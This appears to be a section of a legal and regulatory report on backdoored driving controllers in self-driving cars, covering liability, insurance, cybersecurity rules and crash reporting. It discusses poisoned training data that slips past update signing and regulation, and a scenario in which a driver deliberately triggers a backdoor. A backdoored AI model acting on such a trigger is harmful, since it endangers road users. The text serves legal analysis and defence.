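The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the rules for which cars count as self-driving and who is responsible for how they drive. Each of these cars must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer. If the car needs someone on board who can take over, that person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car needs no such person, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. A company that gives the authorities false safety information, or hides what it knows, commits a crime. In June 2025 the government announced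 that it would bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The manufacturer might argue that it was a victim too, because a supplier or an intruder planted the backdoor. This is a weak defence against a product liability claim, which depends on whether the car was safe when it left the factory. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, confirms that software is a product. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to an innocent victim doesn't shrink even if a third party also contributed to the harm.

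A carmaker has a better defence in British law, which excuses a producer if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. But an English court rejected a similar argument in 2001, in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The suppliers could not tell which bags were infected, but they knew some were, and the judge held that the defence does not cover a known risk. Researchers have published work on backdoored driving controllers since 2020, so a carmaker could hardly claim the risk was unknown.

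### If the lead driver caused the failure on purpose

The table shows who would pay whom under the 2018 Act if a self-driving car in Britain hit the car ahead because the driver in front had deliberately triggered a backdoor.

| Who is hurt | Who pays first | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker, and nobody discovers the fraud | The self-driving car's insurer | The insurer, or the manufacturer if the insurer can prove a defect |
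| The attacker, and the fraud comes to light | Nobody | The attacker, who also owes for damage to the other car |
| A passenger in the self-driving car, or someone in a third car | The self-driving car's insurer | The attacker, the person who planted the backdoor and probably the manufacturer |
| An innocent lead driver who set off the trigger by chance | The self-driving car's insurer | The person who planted the backdoor and the manufacturer |

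The attacker loses the claim even if the backdoor was real. English courts must normally dismiss an injury claim from someone who has been fundamentally dishonest about it, and they can refuse to help a person profit from their own crime. The attacker may also go to prison for fraud or for endangering other road users.

An innocent passenger's main difficulty is that the attacker may have no money. Suppose the passenger's injuries are worth £100,000, and a court finds the attacker 80% responsible and the manufacturer 20%. Under English law, the passenger can recover the full amount from either. If the attacker can't pay, the manufacturer pays £100,000 and has a claim against the attacker for £80,000 that it can't collect. In some American states, a defendant normally pays only its own share, so the passenger would get only £20,000. States also differ on whether a careless company can reduce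 its share by blaming someone who acted deliberately.

The first row of the table is probably the most common outcome, because an insurer that receives a small claim for a gentle collision will usually find it cheaper to pay than to hire experts to examine a neural network.

### Rules on cybersecurity and software updates

Two United Nations regulations come closest to a general duty to keep planted flaws out of cars. One of them, Regulation 155, requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system. The manufacturer must identify threats to its vehicles, manage risks from its suppliers, watch for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Its list of threats covers hardware or software that a supplier has built to allow an attack. The list doesn't name poisoned training data, so protection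 against it depends largely on whether the manufacturer and the approval authority think of it.

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates from tampering, check that they are safe and keep records of which software each vehicle has. If a backdoor came to light, these records would identify the affected cars. But the protection against tampering starts only once the software is finished. If the training data was poisoned, the manufacturer would approve, sign and deliver the backdoored model as a genuine update.

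The United States does not apply either regulation. Its carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity advice is voluntary. A January 2025 Department of Commerce rule instead restricts who may supply the software. It bans the sale of passenger cars containing software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction if that software connects the car to the outside world or can do all of the driving. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connection hardware follows with model year 2030.

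Ordinary cruise control can't do all of the driving, so the driving-software part of the rule doesn't cover a controller like the one in *BADControl*. The rule also depends on who made the software rather than what it does, so it offers no protection against an American insider or a hacker who poisons an American company's data. The rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as source code that people can read. A file of network weights isn't readable in that sense, so a driving model built on open Chinese weights might not qualify.

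### The EU AI Act stops short of cars

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data or the "pre-trained components used in training", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. That would cover both a poisoned dataset and a tampered open model.

But the duty doesn't apply directly to vehicles. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale, as Squire Patton Boggs' *ai act and the auto sector* explains, and the AI Act leaves such products largely to their own laws. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the vehicle-approval regulations among these laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, confirms that only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, and Article 15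 is not one of them.

The duty could still reach cars through future approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles. One of the articles that does apply, reproduced in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes such rules, including the requirements on poisoning. The Commission has no deadline for this. The August 2028 date in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* applies to a different list of products.

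The July amendment says that AI used only for convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Carmakers often sell cruise control as a convenience, but a controller that can ram the car ahead clearly falls under the exception. A PID controller might still fall outside the rules, because it is doubtful whether a formula with three adjustable numbers counts as AI.

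### Which crashes companies have to report

Regulators can only notice a pattern of strange crashes if they hear about them. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which automation was on shortly before the impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, they must also report milder crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

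How much NHTSA would learn about a backdoor therefore depends on the kind of car. If a robotaxi bumped into the car ahead at jogging pace, the company would probably have to report it, because even a bumper repair can cost more than $1,000. If the same thing happened to a car whose driver was supervising its steering and speed, the company would have to report it only if somebody went to hospital. A car with only adaptive cruise control falls outside the order, even if the crash is fatal.

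Britain plans to investigate causes as well as collect reports. The 2024 Act provides for inspectors who can examine incidents involving automated vehicles, enter premises and seize evidence. Their job is to establish what happened without assigning blame. After a suspicious crash, they could ask for the data used to train the controller, which an insurer with a £275 claim would have little reason to do.
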